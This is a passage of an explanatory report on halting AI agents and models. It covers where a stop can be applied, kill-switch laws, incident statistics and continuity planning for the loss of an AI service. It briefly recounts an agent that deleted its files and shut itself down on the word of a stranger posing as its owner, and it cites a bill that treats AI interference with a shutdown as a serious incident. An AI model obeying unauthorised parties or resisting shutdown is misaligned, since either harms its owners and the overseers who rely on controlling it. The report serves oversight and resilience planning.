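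Drills can also teach the wrong response. BEA suggests the co-pilot may have remembered a pitch angle of 12.5 degrees from the take-off stall procedure and combined it with full thrust. That can work near the ground, but in the thin air at cruising height the engines had too little spare power. A pilot is unlikely to even approach a stall more than a few times in a career, so training has to cover the conditions in which the fallback will start. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 firefighters, police and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, but on 20 December it ran short of its own people.

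Aviation learns a great deal from accidents because independent investigators publish what they find. Search teams took almost two years to find the flight recorders on the Atlantic seabed, and the final report came out more than three years after the crash. The BEA, which does not try to assign blame, addressed 41 safety recommendations to aviation authorities. Waymo published its own account within three days, but outsiders had no independent confirmation of the central cause.

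The rules for returning to service differ even more. Japan's reactors had to meet new safety standards after Fukushima, and the first to restart under them did so in August 2015. Waymo's cars returned to service after a day, before the company had finished updating their software. The power cut was ending, and a quick return is easier to defend when the worst likely result is a traffic jam. But moving to a safe state can also injure someone. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Regulators suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later gave up its robotaxi business.

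### Where the comparison with general-purpose AI breaks down

An engineer can calculate a reactor's decay heat before anyone builds the reactor, because the same physics applies to every shutdown. No one can calculate the effects of stopping a general-purpose AI model in the same way, because they depend on how people are using it. One model could be drafting a discharge letter, checking payments and helping a technician restart a pump all at once. Stopping it would delay the letter, let fraud through or leave the pump half started. A safe state can be defined only for each use, and the provider usually does not know enough about the uses to do so.

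Degraded modes are also less precisely defined for AI than for aircraft. When an aircraft's flight controls drop to alternate law, the pilot can look up which protections are lost. A firm that switches to a weaker AI model has no such list and has to find the new mistakes by testing the model on its own tasks.

Aircraft stay in service for decades, so the lessons of Air France 447 still applied to the A330s that were flying when the report came out. A three-year inquiry into an AI model would probably end after the provider had retired the model. Investigators would have to look for causes that persist across versions, such as how the provider tests updates or who has the authority to suspend a service. Rules for return to service face the same difficulty, since a provider may replace the failed model instead of restoring it.

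The comparison holds better for a single, well-defined use. A hospital can decide that the safe state for its letter-drafting system is off, with doctors writing the letters themselves, and can measure how long they could keep that up. A provider that stops a model for all its customers at once could overload their fallbacks, much as the power cut overloaded Waymo's remote assistants. A safe state is harder still to define for an AI agent, because the safety of halting it depends on which step of its task it has reached.

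## Stopping an AI system that is in use

An AI agent has at least two parts, and they usually run on different companies' computers. The model produces text, such as a request to pay an invoice, and an ordinary program carries out the request using the passwords and accounts the deployer has given it. If the provider stops the model, the program may still act on requests it has already received. If the deployer stops the program, the bank may still send payments it has already accepted.

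### Six places to halt an agent

Perez, a law professor, identifies six places where someone can halt an agent.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What the halt achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its provider | The model produces no new instructions | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| The connections to tools | The deployer | The agent loses access to, say, the bank account | The program keeps running and may retry or use another tool |
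| The program's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The program stops | The model still answers other users, and the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The model's provider | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with some actions under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | The system loses the computing power it needs | Existing controls restrict who can buy chips, not how owners run them |
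| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | The equipment switches off | Equipment elsewhere keeps running, and the cut may corrupt the records |

Stopping the agent in any of these ways does not undo what it has already done in other systems. Emails it has sent stay sent, and its payments, orders and changes to records stand until someone corrects them.

Halts near the bottom of the table tend to affect more people unconnected to the agent. A deployer can cancel one agent's bank password without disturbing anyone else, but cutting the power to a data centre stops every customer's work there. Some deployers also control more of the places in the table than others. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers controls the first four and can switch off the server room. A firm that rents everything may control only the connections to tools, so it needs to know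 in advance whom to call about the rest.

Cutting the power can also disable whatever was keeping a system safe. Perez gives the example of a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. Hand brakes and air brakes held it in place. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off its fuel and electrics, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. On a smaller scale, an agent that controls a building's heating could leave a boiler running if it loses power before turning the boiler off.

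### A batch of payments halted midway

Suppose a firm's agent is paying 200 suppliers £5,000 each, at a rate of 60 payments an hour. For each one it reads the invoice, sends an instruction to the bank and records the payment in the firm's ledger. A member of staff notices that the bank details on one invoice look wrong and halts the agent. The batch is then in four different states:

| Payments | State when the agent stops | What staff should do |
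|---|---|---|
| 120 | Paid and recorded in the ledger | Check the bank details and try to recover any money that went to the wrong account |
| 4 | Paid but missing from the ledger | Check them in the same way and add them to the ledger |
| 6 | Accepted by the bank for release later that day | Ask the bank to hold them, then release or cancel each one |
| 70 | Not started | Check them and pay the urgent ones by hand |

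Restarting an AI agent carelessly could do more damage than the original fault. Suppose an agent is stopped while paying 200 suppliers £5,000 each, when the ledger records 120 payments but the bank already has 130. If the agent resumes from the ledger, it will make the other 80 payments, including ten that the bank already has, so the firm pays £50,000 twice. If it starts again from the top of the list, it repeats 130 payments, worth £650,000. If nobody restarts it, 70 suppliers go without a total of £350,000.

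The best first step is to have the bank refuse new instructions from the agent's account, so that no more money can leave by that route, whatever the model or program does next. If staff instead began by asking the provider to stop the model, the program could still send any instructions it was already holding. Switching off the program's server would prevent that, but could destroy the program's record of what it had sent. Once the bank is refusing new instructions, staff can ask it to hold the six scheduled payments. They can then pause the program, copy its records and shut it down.

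They need to preserve the bank's list of instructions, the ledger as it stood when the agent was halted, the program's log, and the invoices the agent read. They should also record the model's version and the instructions it had, because the provider may change either before anyone investigates. Perez recommends keeping essential records where an agent cannot alter them, and testing that the copies can be restored.

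Reversing the payments is harder. The firm can cancel the scheduled ones, but recovering money it has already sent depends on the receiving bank and on the money still being there. The firm also has to correct the ledger and write to any supplier who received a false notice of payment.

Before restarting, someone has to confirm that the bank's list, the ledger and the program's log match on all 200 payments, and that the new batch contains only those still owed. Staff also need to know why the wrong details got through. If an attacker altered the firm's supplier list, the agent will repeat the mistake, and so will anyone using that list. A trial run with a few small payments is a sensible last check. If every payment has a unique reference and the bank rejects repeats, an error in the restart list does much less harm.

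Perez suggests that the law could require a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. With a two-hour hold on every payment, the firm in the example could still cancel its last 120 payments, worth £600,000, instead of only six. Suppliers would get their money two hours later, which rarely matters. The same delay could be dangerous when an agent orders blood for an operating theatre, and Perez would exempt such cases.

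### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez analysed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. Fixed rules settled most disagreements, and Perez decided the hardest cases. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

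In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. This figure includes systems that were withdrawn after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then carried on with its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days.

Technical cut-offs built into the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew 76 systems themselves, government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34.

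The study also examined whether someone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technical means were missing in 126.

This pattern reverses for the most independent systems, which Perez calls agentic. Technical means were missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases that lacked something, and in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about software agents such as one that pays invoices.

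With agentic systems, people more often failed to use an available stop than lacked the means to stop the system. About 38 of the 120 agentic incidents ended in a stop. In 35 of the remaining 82, something needed to stop the system was missing. In the other 47, a stop was available but nobody used it, so a law that only required companies to install more switches would not have helped.

The finding that missing authority is usually the problem depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in legal authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases were counted as technical gaps instead, the share attributed to missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez's own test reclassifies only the cases where the rule had settled a disagreement, which lowers the share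 to 68%.

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Even when they agree, they can both be wrong, since different models often make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 of the classifications they agreed on, mostly chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

Like other incident databases, this one over-represents failures that people notice and report, especially recent and visible harms such as deepfakes. It probably also understates how often people stop a system in time, because a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and people stop half of them in time. If 5% of the stopped cases and 20% of the others reach the database, it will contain 25 stopped cases and 100 others. The share of incidents in which nobody stopped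 the system in time would then be 80% in the database, although the true figure was 50%.

### Who can order a stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world. Seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something, but only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete of the national ones. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require them to suspend it.

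The United States has no such law, but a bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create one. The table compares the bill with the European and Korean laws.

| | EU AI Act | Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a running system | The person overseeing it, or the deployer | The head of any central government agency, by a request the company must normally obey | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by an order to the company |
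| When | If the deployer has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must suspend use | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | After a serious incident of a defined kind |
| Condition after the halt | A "safe state", which the law does not define | Not specified | The company must keep the model and its operating records |
| Status in October 2026 | Adopted, but the stop requirement does not apply yet | In force | A bill, not enacted |

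The EU law requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Public authorities cannot press the button themselves, but they can order a company to withdraw or recall a system. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

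The requirement for a safe state goes beyond an off switch, but companies have to work out for themselves what it means. The payments agent might count as safely halted once it can send no more instructions, or the firm might also have to hold the six scheduled payments and record the four missing ones. Perez found no law in force that sets the order in which to stop the parts of a system, or that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

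Korea's power is broader, but an agency could request a shutdown from a company that has no means of carrying it out, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown. A newer law on AI, in force since January 2026, funds research on how to implement the shutdown. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

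Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the American bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). By early October it had not advanced beyond a subcommittee. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off particular users or kinds of use, and shut the system down.

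The government could give an order only after an incident occurred. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, and interference with a shutdown, which could happen before anyone is hurt. A company could ask the government to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

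Deployers might get little or no warning. The provider would have to tell users about an order as soon as practicable, which could be after the service had stopped. Some customers learned of the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models only after they had lost service. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill directs the government to consider requiring a way to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but the government could decide not to require one.

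### California's clause on critical infrastructure

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. When carrying out a shutdown, they would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supplies. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Of the proposals Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act also addresses the harm a shutdown can do.

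The clause required a developer to consider, among other things, the disruption a shutdown would cause, but it did not forbid a disruptive shutdown. For example, if a water company used a model to control its pumps, the developer might have cut off other customers first and given the water company a few hours to switch to manual control. But a developer can weigh a disruption only if it knows who depends on the model and what they would do without it, and developers often don't know this. The bill would have worked better if it had required critical customers to tell the developer what fallback they had and how long it took to start.

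### Stopping too late and stopping needlessly

Even a simple stop button involves a trade-off between these two mistakes. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video showed people passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. But a sudden stop can make riders fall, so Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons until an escalator strangled a rider there too. Perez recounts both cases.

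Stops ordered by governments involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. In March 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. The aircraft turned out to have a serious design flaw. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling, but a court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The halt eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, according to one estimate. Nobody knows how many accidents it prevented, if any, so it is hard to say whether it was necessary.

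An AI agent can also stop mistakenly because it obeys someone who has no right to stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had adopted its owner's display name. Stop commands therefore need proof of who sent them. Some researchers have proposed processors that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. This would make late stops less likely, but a missed renewal could halt thousands of systems that were working properly.

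A simple calculation shows when an early stop is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that stopping now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is the better choice when:

p × H > C

In the payments example, suppose 70 invoices are still unpaid when a warning suggests that a thief has changed the bank details on all of them. If the warning is right and the firm pays them, it will lose £350,000. If the firm has no other way to pay suppliers, stopping the system might cost £35,000 in late fees and missed deliveries, so it should stop only if the probability that the warning is right is above 10%. If a clerk can check and pay the urgent invoices by hand, stopping might cost only £3,500, and the firm should stop if the probability is above 1%.

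Suppose the firm receives 20 warnings like this and one is real. Stopping every time prevents a loss of £350,000. It costs £700,000 without the clerk and £70,000 with the clerk, so a firm with a fallback can afford the 19 needless stops. It still has to pay to keep the clerk in practice, and must take care that staff do not start ignoring warnings because most are false.

Waiting for better evidence before stopping an AI system is often the most expensive choice. If an AI agent pays 60 suppliers an hour and staff need an hour to check a warning, £300,000 may be lost before they finish. A two-hour hold on each payment would give them time to cancel those payments if the warning proved right.

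A firm can also make stopping less disruptive by limiting what it stops or by delaying the stop briefly. It could block payments only to suppliers whose bank details have changed recently, and let the rest go through. It could also let the agent finish the payment it is making and stop before the next. Similarly, when a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

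When a provider stops a model for everyone, most of the disruption falls on customers whose work the provider cannot see. The provider may wait too long if it assumes that none of them has a fallback, or cut off a hospital that has no alternative if it assumes that they all do. It could make a better decision with a list of critical customers that shows when each last tested its fallback.

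## How organisations plan for the loss of an AI service

Organisations prepare fallbacks for the loss of an AI service through *continuity planning*, which banks and hospitals were using for fires, floods and computer failures long before they used AI. Most of the method applies to AI services unchanged. The main addition is that the plan also has to cover a service that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

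### From a list of services to an exit plan

Planners at the bank that uses an AI model to screen payments would work through six steps:

1. **List the essential services.** A service is something customers would miss, such as being able to send a payment, and not a piece of software.
2. **Trace what each service depends on.** Sending a payment depends on the screening model, its provider, the cloud that runs it, the login system and the staff who review flagged payments.
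3. **Set an impact tolerance.** The bank decides how much disruption its customers can bear, for example four hours without payments.
4. **Choose a fallback.** It has to start within the tolerance and last as long as the failure might.
5. **Test it.** Staff switch to the fallback under realistic conditions and time each stage.
6. **Plan an exit from the supplier.** A fallback covers hours or weeks. An exit plan covers a permanent loss, such as a provider going bankrupt or retiring the model. It sets out how much notice the supplier must give, how the bank gets its records back, and how long a replacement would take.

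A bank that chooses its fallback before setting a tolerance for how long the service can be interrupted could easily buy the wrong one, such as a contract with a second provider that takes two days to activate. If a test shows that the fallback is too slow, the bank has to speed it up or depend less on the AI. Lengthening the tolerance instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the tolerance is meant to reflect how long an interruption customers can bear.

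### Recovery objectives

Engineers turn the tolerance into two targets for each system. The *recovery time objective* is how soon the system must be working again after it fails. The *recovery point objective* is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, measured as a length of time. A bank with a recovery point objective of 15 minutes has to copy its payment records at least every 15 minutes.

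A system's recovery time objective should be shorter than the impact tolerance of the service it supports, because the service may need several systems to recover one after another. If the payment records take an hour to restore and the screening program then takes two hours to start, a service with a four-hour tolerance has an hour left for everything else.

Recent copies are much less useful after a silent error. Suppose a bank's model starts passing fraudulent payments at 9:00 and staff notice at noon. The copy from 11:45 is complete and up to date, but it includes nearly three hours of fraudulent payments marked as legitimate. The bank has to go back to the last time it knew the model was working and screen every later payment again, so it needs to keep the original payment details as well as the model's decisions.

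### A time budget for payment screening

The bank's four-hour tolerance has to cover detecting the failure, deciding to switch, and switching. In the example below, the outage starts at night, when few people are watching.

| Stage | Outage | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 90 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Decide to switch | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Switch to the fallback | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
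| Total | 2 hours 45 minutes | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| Compared with the tolerance | 75 minutes to spare | 15 minutes over |

With the same staff and the same fallback, the bank meets the tolerance in one case and misses it in the other. Deciding and switching together take 75 minutes, so the bank has to detect any failure within 165 minutes to stay within the tolerance. It could also let the night shift switch without calling a manager. If that cut the decision to ten minutes, the silent error would end after 3 hours and 55 minutes.

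A fallback that starts in time may still be too slow. Suppose 6,000 payments arrive each hour and queue during the outage. If the fallback can screen 8,000 an hour, the first payments wait 2 hours and 45 minutes, and later ones wait less. If it can screen only 5,000 an hour, the queue keeps growing, and payments that arrive more than 6 hours and 15 minutes after the outage began wait more than four hours. The bank then breaches its tolerance long after its staff thought they had dealt with the problem.

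### A tolerance for wrong answers

Because the service never goes down, the silent error breaches the four-hour tolerance only if the bank measures the time from when the model begins to make mistakes. Shelby therefore advises firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as having failed.

A time limit on errors would still be too crude, because a severe fault does more harm per hour than a mild one. Suppose one payment in 200 is fraudulent, or 30 an hour, and the model normally misses 2% of them. The bank could decide to tolerate at most 40 extra missed frauds per incident. A fault that makes the model miss half of all frauds adds 14.4 an hour and reaches that limit in 2 hours and 47 minutes, while one that makes it miss a tenth takes 16 hours and 40 minutes.

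The bank could detect the fault by feeding the model 20 made-up fraudulent payments every hour, none of which would leave the bank. Suppose it switches to the fallback whenever the model misses four or more of the 20. If the misses are independent, chance alone will cause about five needless switches a year. A fault that makes the model miss half will almost certainly show up in the first hourly test, while one that makes it miss a tenth will take seven or eight hours on average. Deciding and switching takes another 75 minutes, so the bank would normally be on the fallback within the limit in either case. But the made-up payments have to resemble current frauds, or the model may keep catching them while missing new kinds.

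### Shelby's five steps

Shelby's method for financial firms adds AI to the continuity plans they already have:

1. **Map AI to services.** The firm lists every AI component behind each important service. Firms often miss some, because a vendor has built AI into a product or a team has added it to a workflow without telling the people who keep the list.
2. **Rank each dependency** by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it.
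3. **Extend the impact tolerance** to cover correctness, with tests and thresholds that trigger the fallback.
4. **Provide a real fallback.** It needs staff, skills and regular use.
5. **Add up the dependence on each provider.** A firm might use one company's model for customer service, internal tools and checking new customers' documents. Losing any one of these might be tolerable, but the firm would lose all three together.

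Shelby considers the fourth step the most important and the most neglected, and writes that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". An auditor can check whether a fallback is resourced by asking who would do the work if the service failed tomorrow, and when they last did it.

The third step is harder for a firm that rents its model. Shelby acknowledges that such a firm can't see inside the model and that the provider may change it without notice. The bank can still test the model with made-up payments, since it only needs to see the answers, but it will detect a change only after it has happened.

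Firms also tend to divide the work badly. AI risk specialists check whether a model is accurate and fair, while a different department plans for interruptions. Shelby says the two rarely share a list of systems, so a model can pass every fairness check and still have no fallback. He proposes putting AI resilience under the senior manager who is already responsible for keeping services running. His paper reports no trial of the method, so its benefits are unproven.

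### What financial rules require

British financial firms must identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The transition period ended in 2025. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two main regulators, has said that these rules apply to AI as to any other technology and that it plans no separate ones. Shelby describes an impact tolerance as a limit on the "duration or extent" of disruption, so a bank can add a limit on wrong answers without waiting for a new rule.

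The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and treats AI that supports a financial service as information technology. It requires firms to set recovery time and recovery point objectives, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and prepare exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions.

In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India published FREE-AI, a framework for AI in finance. It recommended that firms extend their continuity plans to cover models whose performance gets worse as well as systems that stop, and that they test their fallbacks in drills. The recommendations suit AI better than a rule about downtime, but they are not binding.

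Regulators in the EU and the UK can also supervise some of the suppliers. The EU's first list of critical technology suppliers, published in November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that large AI and cloud companies were still expected to be designated there.

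Designation lets EU supervisors inspect a supplier and recommend changes, but the supplier's customers are still responsible for their own fallbacks. Designation could even lead to customers needing one, because national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using a service if its supplier leaves a serious risk uncorrected. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervision would cover Amazon but not Anthropic, so EU supervisors might examine how the data centres recover without examining how Anthropic tests its updates.

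### How many firms have tested a fallback

Shelby cites official figures on how many firms use AI, but these do not measure how well firms have prepared to lose it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in November 2024 that about three-quarters of financial firms were using AI and that another tenth planned to start within three years. Shelby infers from how firms divide responsibilities that many of them have left AI out of their continuity plans, but does not count how many have tested a fallback.

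Thoughtworks makes a similar claim about businesses in general, writing that many worry far less about the resilience of AI than they would about that of a database. It gives no survey data and, as a consultancy, could profit if companies agreed. The same caution applies to polls from companies that sell backup or monitoring software. Their respondents may be existing customers, and a "yes" to a question such as "do you have a plan?" could mean either a rehearsed fallback or a document that staff have forgotten.

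If 80% of firms say they have a fallback, half of those tested it in the past year, and 70% of the tests succeeded, then only 28% of all firms have a fallback that recently worked, although 80% could truthfully be reported as prepared. A regulator could get a much better figure by asking firms when they last tested the fallback, how long the switch took, and what share of normal work the fallback handled. For software teams, Thoughtworks suggests a simple check of whether output falls by half as soon as an AI coding assistant goes down.

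### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service failed around the world for almost 24 hours, testing many continuity plans at once. The outage disabled some AI tools, although AI did not cause it. Microsoft's Copilot lost features that depend on email, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connections that let their models read Microsoft mail, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A firm that maps what its AI depends on should therefore include the software the AI reads from and writes to.

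Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that affected the servers connecting users to their email. Three ordinary events exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then failed too.

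Microsoft's own fallbacks helped to cause the outage and spread it. About 15 hours earlier, Microsoft had routinely switched Teams traffic to a backup route. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and a safeguard that should have contained the problem also failed. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful machines. A bank should test its fallback with the volume and equipment it would have in a real failure.

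El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that users lost service at 16:20 UTC, but that Microsoft did not conclude until 19:20 that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. A bank that waited for that diagnosis would have used three of its four hours before deciding anything. It would do better to switch when its own service fails, whatever the cause.

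Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, and its normal tools could not quickly reverse a change that old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and reconnect it. Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) describes staff exchanging more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggling to keep track of theories and decisions. A continuity plan can prevent some of that confusion by naming one person to keep the record.

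Many customers kept their main business going by telephone and fax. Withers, Loh and Landauro report in *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth* that most of the large institutions affected said their core systems were still running. The insurer Aviva, which was due to report its earnings during the outage, had tested one of similar scale about two weeks earlier. It gave out alternative phone numbers and transferred recordings by Bluetooth. The stock exchange operator Euronext took calls from listed companies and checked callers' identities, since criminals could exploit the confusion.

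The fallbacks were slower, however, and worked better for some tasks than others. Traders could still make deals, but confirmations piled up, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft outage sends traders back to phones and fax*. In Singapore, some banks could not complete financing deals. One wealth manager there said his firm would be "in the red zone" if the outage lasted more than 24 hours, a limit that is in effect an informal impact tolerance.

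Traders at one broker used WhatsApp more during the outage, while HSBC reminded its employees not to use WhatsApp or personal email to get around it. If a plan names an approved alternative, staff do not have to choose between breaking the rules and stopping work.

Accounts differ on whether any messages were lost. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says that all of them eventually arrived, and El Cronista says that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. But Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays a report that some emails never reached their recipients. Both could be true if the system returned those emails to their senders, who could resend them. Microsoft had doubled how long its system kept trying to deliver mail, from 24 to 48 hours, which probably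 saved many messages.

After Microsoft restored the service, PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) advised customers to check important transactions against their notifications, and warned that restarting automated work without checking could create duplicate requests.

This evidence doesn't show how much the plans helped. Aviva might have coped without its rehearsal, and nobody has compared firms that tested their plans with similar firms that didn't. Email is also one of the easier services to replace, because everyone already has a telephone and knows how to use it, whereas a bank whose AI screens 6,000 payments an hour has no equally familiar substitute.

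### A legal minimum without AI

Perez proposes that the law require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain essential services while their AI is interrupted. Regulators would set a minimum level of service for each sector, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. The authority that can order an AI system to stop would need a similar plan, so that it could still work without the system it had stopped.

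Perez argues that no existing continuity law requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. He cites American continuity rules on health data, the electricity grid and banking, and the EU AI Act, which only permits backup plans as a way to make high-risk systems more robust. British financial rules come closer, because a bank that must stay within its impact tolerance when its AI fails needs another way to provide the service. But the alternative could be a second AI model, which might fail at the same time, so Perez's proposed duty to be able to operate without AI would still add something.

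The main objection is cost, which Perez does not estimate. Suppose the minimum for payments is a rule-based program that costs £300,000 a year to maintain and ten trained staff at £35,000 each. A bank with two million customers would pay £650,000 a year, or about 33p per customer. A small bank with 50,000 customers might need the same program but only one trained member of staff, and would pay £335,000 a year, or £6.70 per customer. The duty could therefore push small banks out of the market or discourage them from using AI. They could share one program to spread the cost, but a fault in it would then affect all of them.

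If the large bank expects to need the minimum service once every five years, each use costs it £3.25 million. The service is worth buying if it prevents more harm than that each time, or about £1.60 per customer. Even then, the bank may not buy it voluntarily. If an interruption would cost the bank £1 million and its customers another £5 million, the bank would save money by going without the service, and its customers would bear most of the loss. This is the best argument for requiring the service by law, but it applies only where customers can't easily protect themselves or move elsewhere.

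The cost also depends on how strictly regulators interpret "without AI". A firm might prefer to pay for a rival model, which could often handle the full volume of payments. Regulators could accept a rival model for brief outages and require a fallback without AI only where a long interruption would endanger lives or cut people off from their money. They would then have to decide the minimum service that fallback must provide. A bank might process only wages, rent and payments to people the customer has paid before, and hold everything else until screening resumes.

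## National backups for satellite timing, electricity and payments

A bank can keep a rule-based program ready in case its AI fails, but it cannot restart the power grid, replace GPS or run a national card network. Backups for services like these have to work for everyone at once, and each user has little reason to pay for them.

### Why societies buy too few backups

Suppose a radio signal that could back up GPS costs £50 million, and each of 1,000 companies would gain £100,000 from it. Together they would gain £100 million, so the signal is worth building. But no company will spend £50 million to gain £100,000, and any company can receive the signal without paying for it. Economists call such a signal a *public good*.

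A company that buys an accurate clock for its own network gets something that others cannot use for free, but it may still buy too cheap a clock because much of the damage from a failure falls on other people. If a phone company's clocks drift, for example, ambulance crews can lose their connection. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination*, which covers uses such as air traffic control radar and data centres, found signs that buyers' incentives were too weak compared with the wider economic loss.

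Politicians have a similar problem. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a government with a five-year term has about a 90% chance of leaving office before anyone needs the backup. In that case, opponents can criticize the cost of the backup, and the government has no benefit to point to.

### How long a clock can manage alone

GPS is one of several satellite navigation systems. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver compares signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and correct its own clock, so a fixed receiver can serve as a cheap and very accurate clock. London Economics' *Economic benefits of resilient PNT in the UK* (2022) notes that people usually attribute the spread of satellite timing to its global coverage and zero cost.

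The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-edge timing technology to protect vital services* explains that mobile networks use satellite signals to keep 5G base stations transmitting in coordinated time slots, which prevents interference between them. Stock exchanges use the signals to timestamp trades, and ports, ships and emergency services use them mainly to determine position.

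When the signal disappears, a local clock carries on alone, which engineers call *holdover*. If the clock was right at the start and runs at a constant wrong speed, then:

time error = rate error × time since the signal was lost

A clock that runs fast by one part in 10 billion gains 8.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) a day. Many 5G base stations have to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time. European rules allow the fastest traders' clocks to be off by up to 100 microseconds.

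| Rate error | Error after a day | Time to reach 1.5 microseconds | Time to reach 100 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in 1 billion | 86 microseconds | 25 minutes | 28 hours |
| One part in 10 billion | 8.6 microseconds | 4 hours | 12 days |
| One part in 100 billion | 0.86 microseconds | 42 hours | 4 months |
| One part in 1 trillion | 0.09 microseconds | 17 days | 3 years |

As a rough guide, a good quartz clock in a temperature-controlled case matches the performance in the second row, and small atomic clocks match the third or do better. Real clocks change speed as they age or warm up, which shortens these times. The same clock could keep a trading firm within the rules for more than a week but become too inaccurate for a phone mast within hours.

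### What an outage would cost

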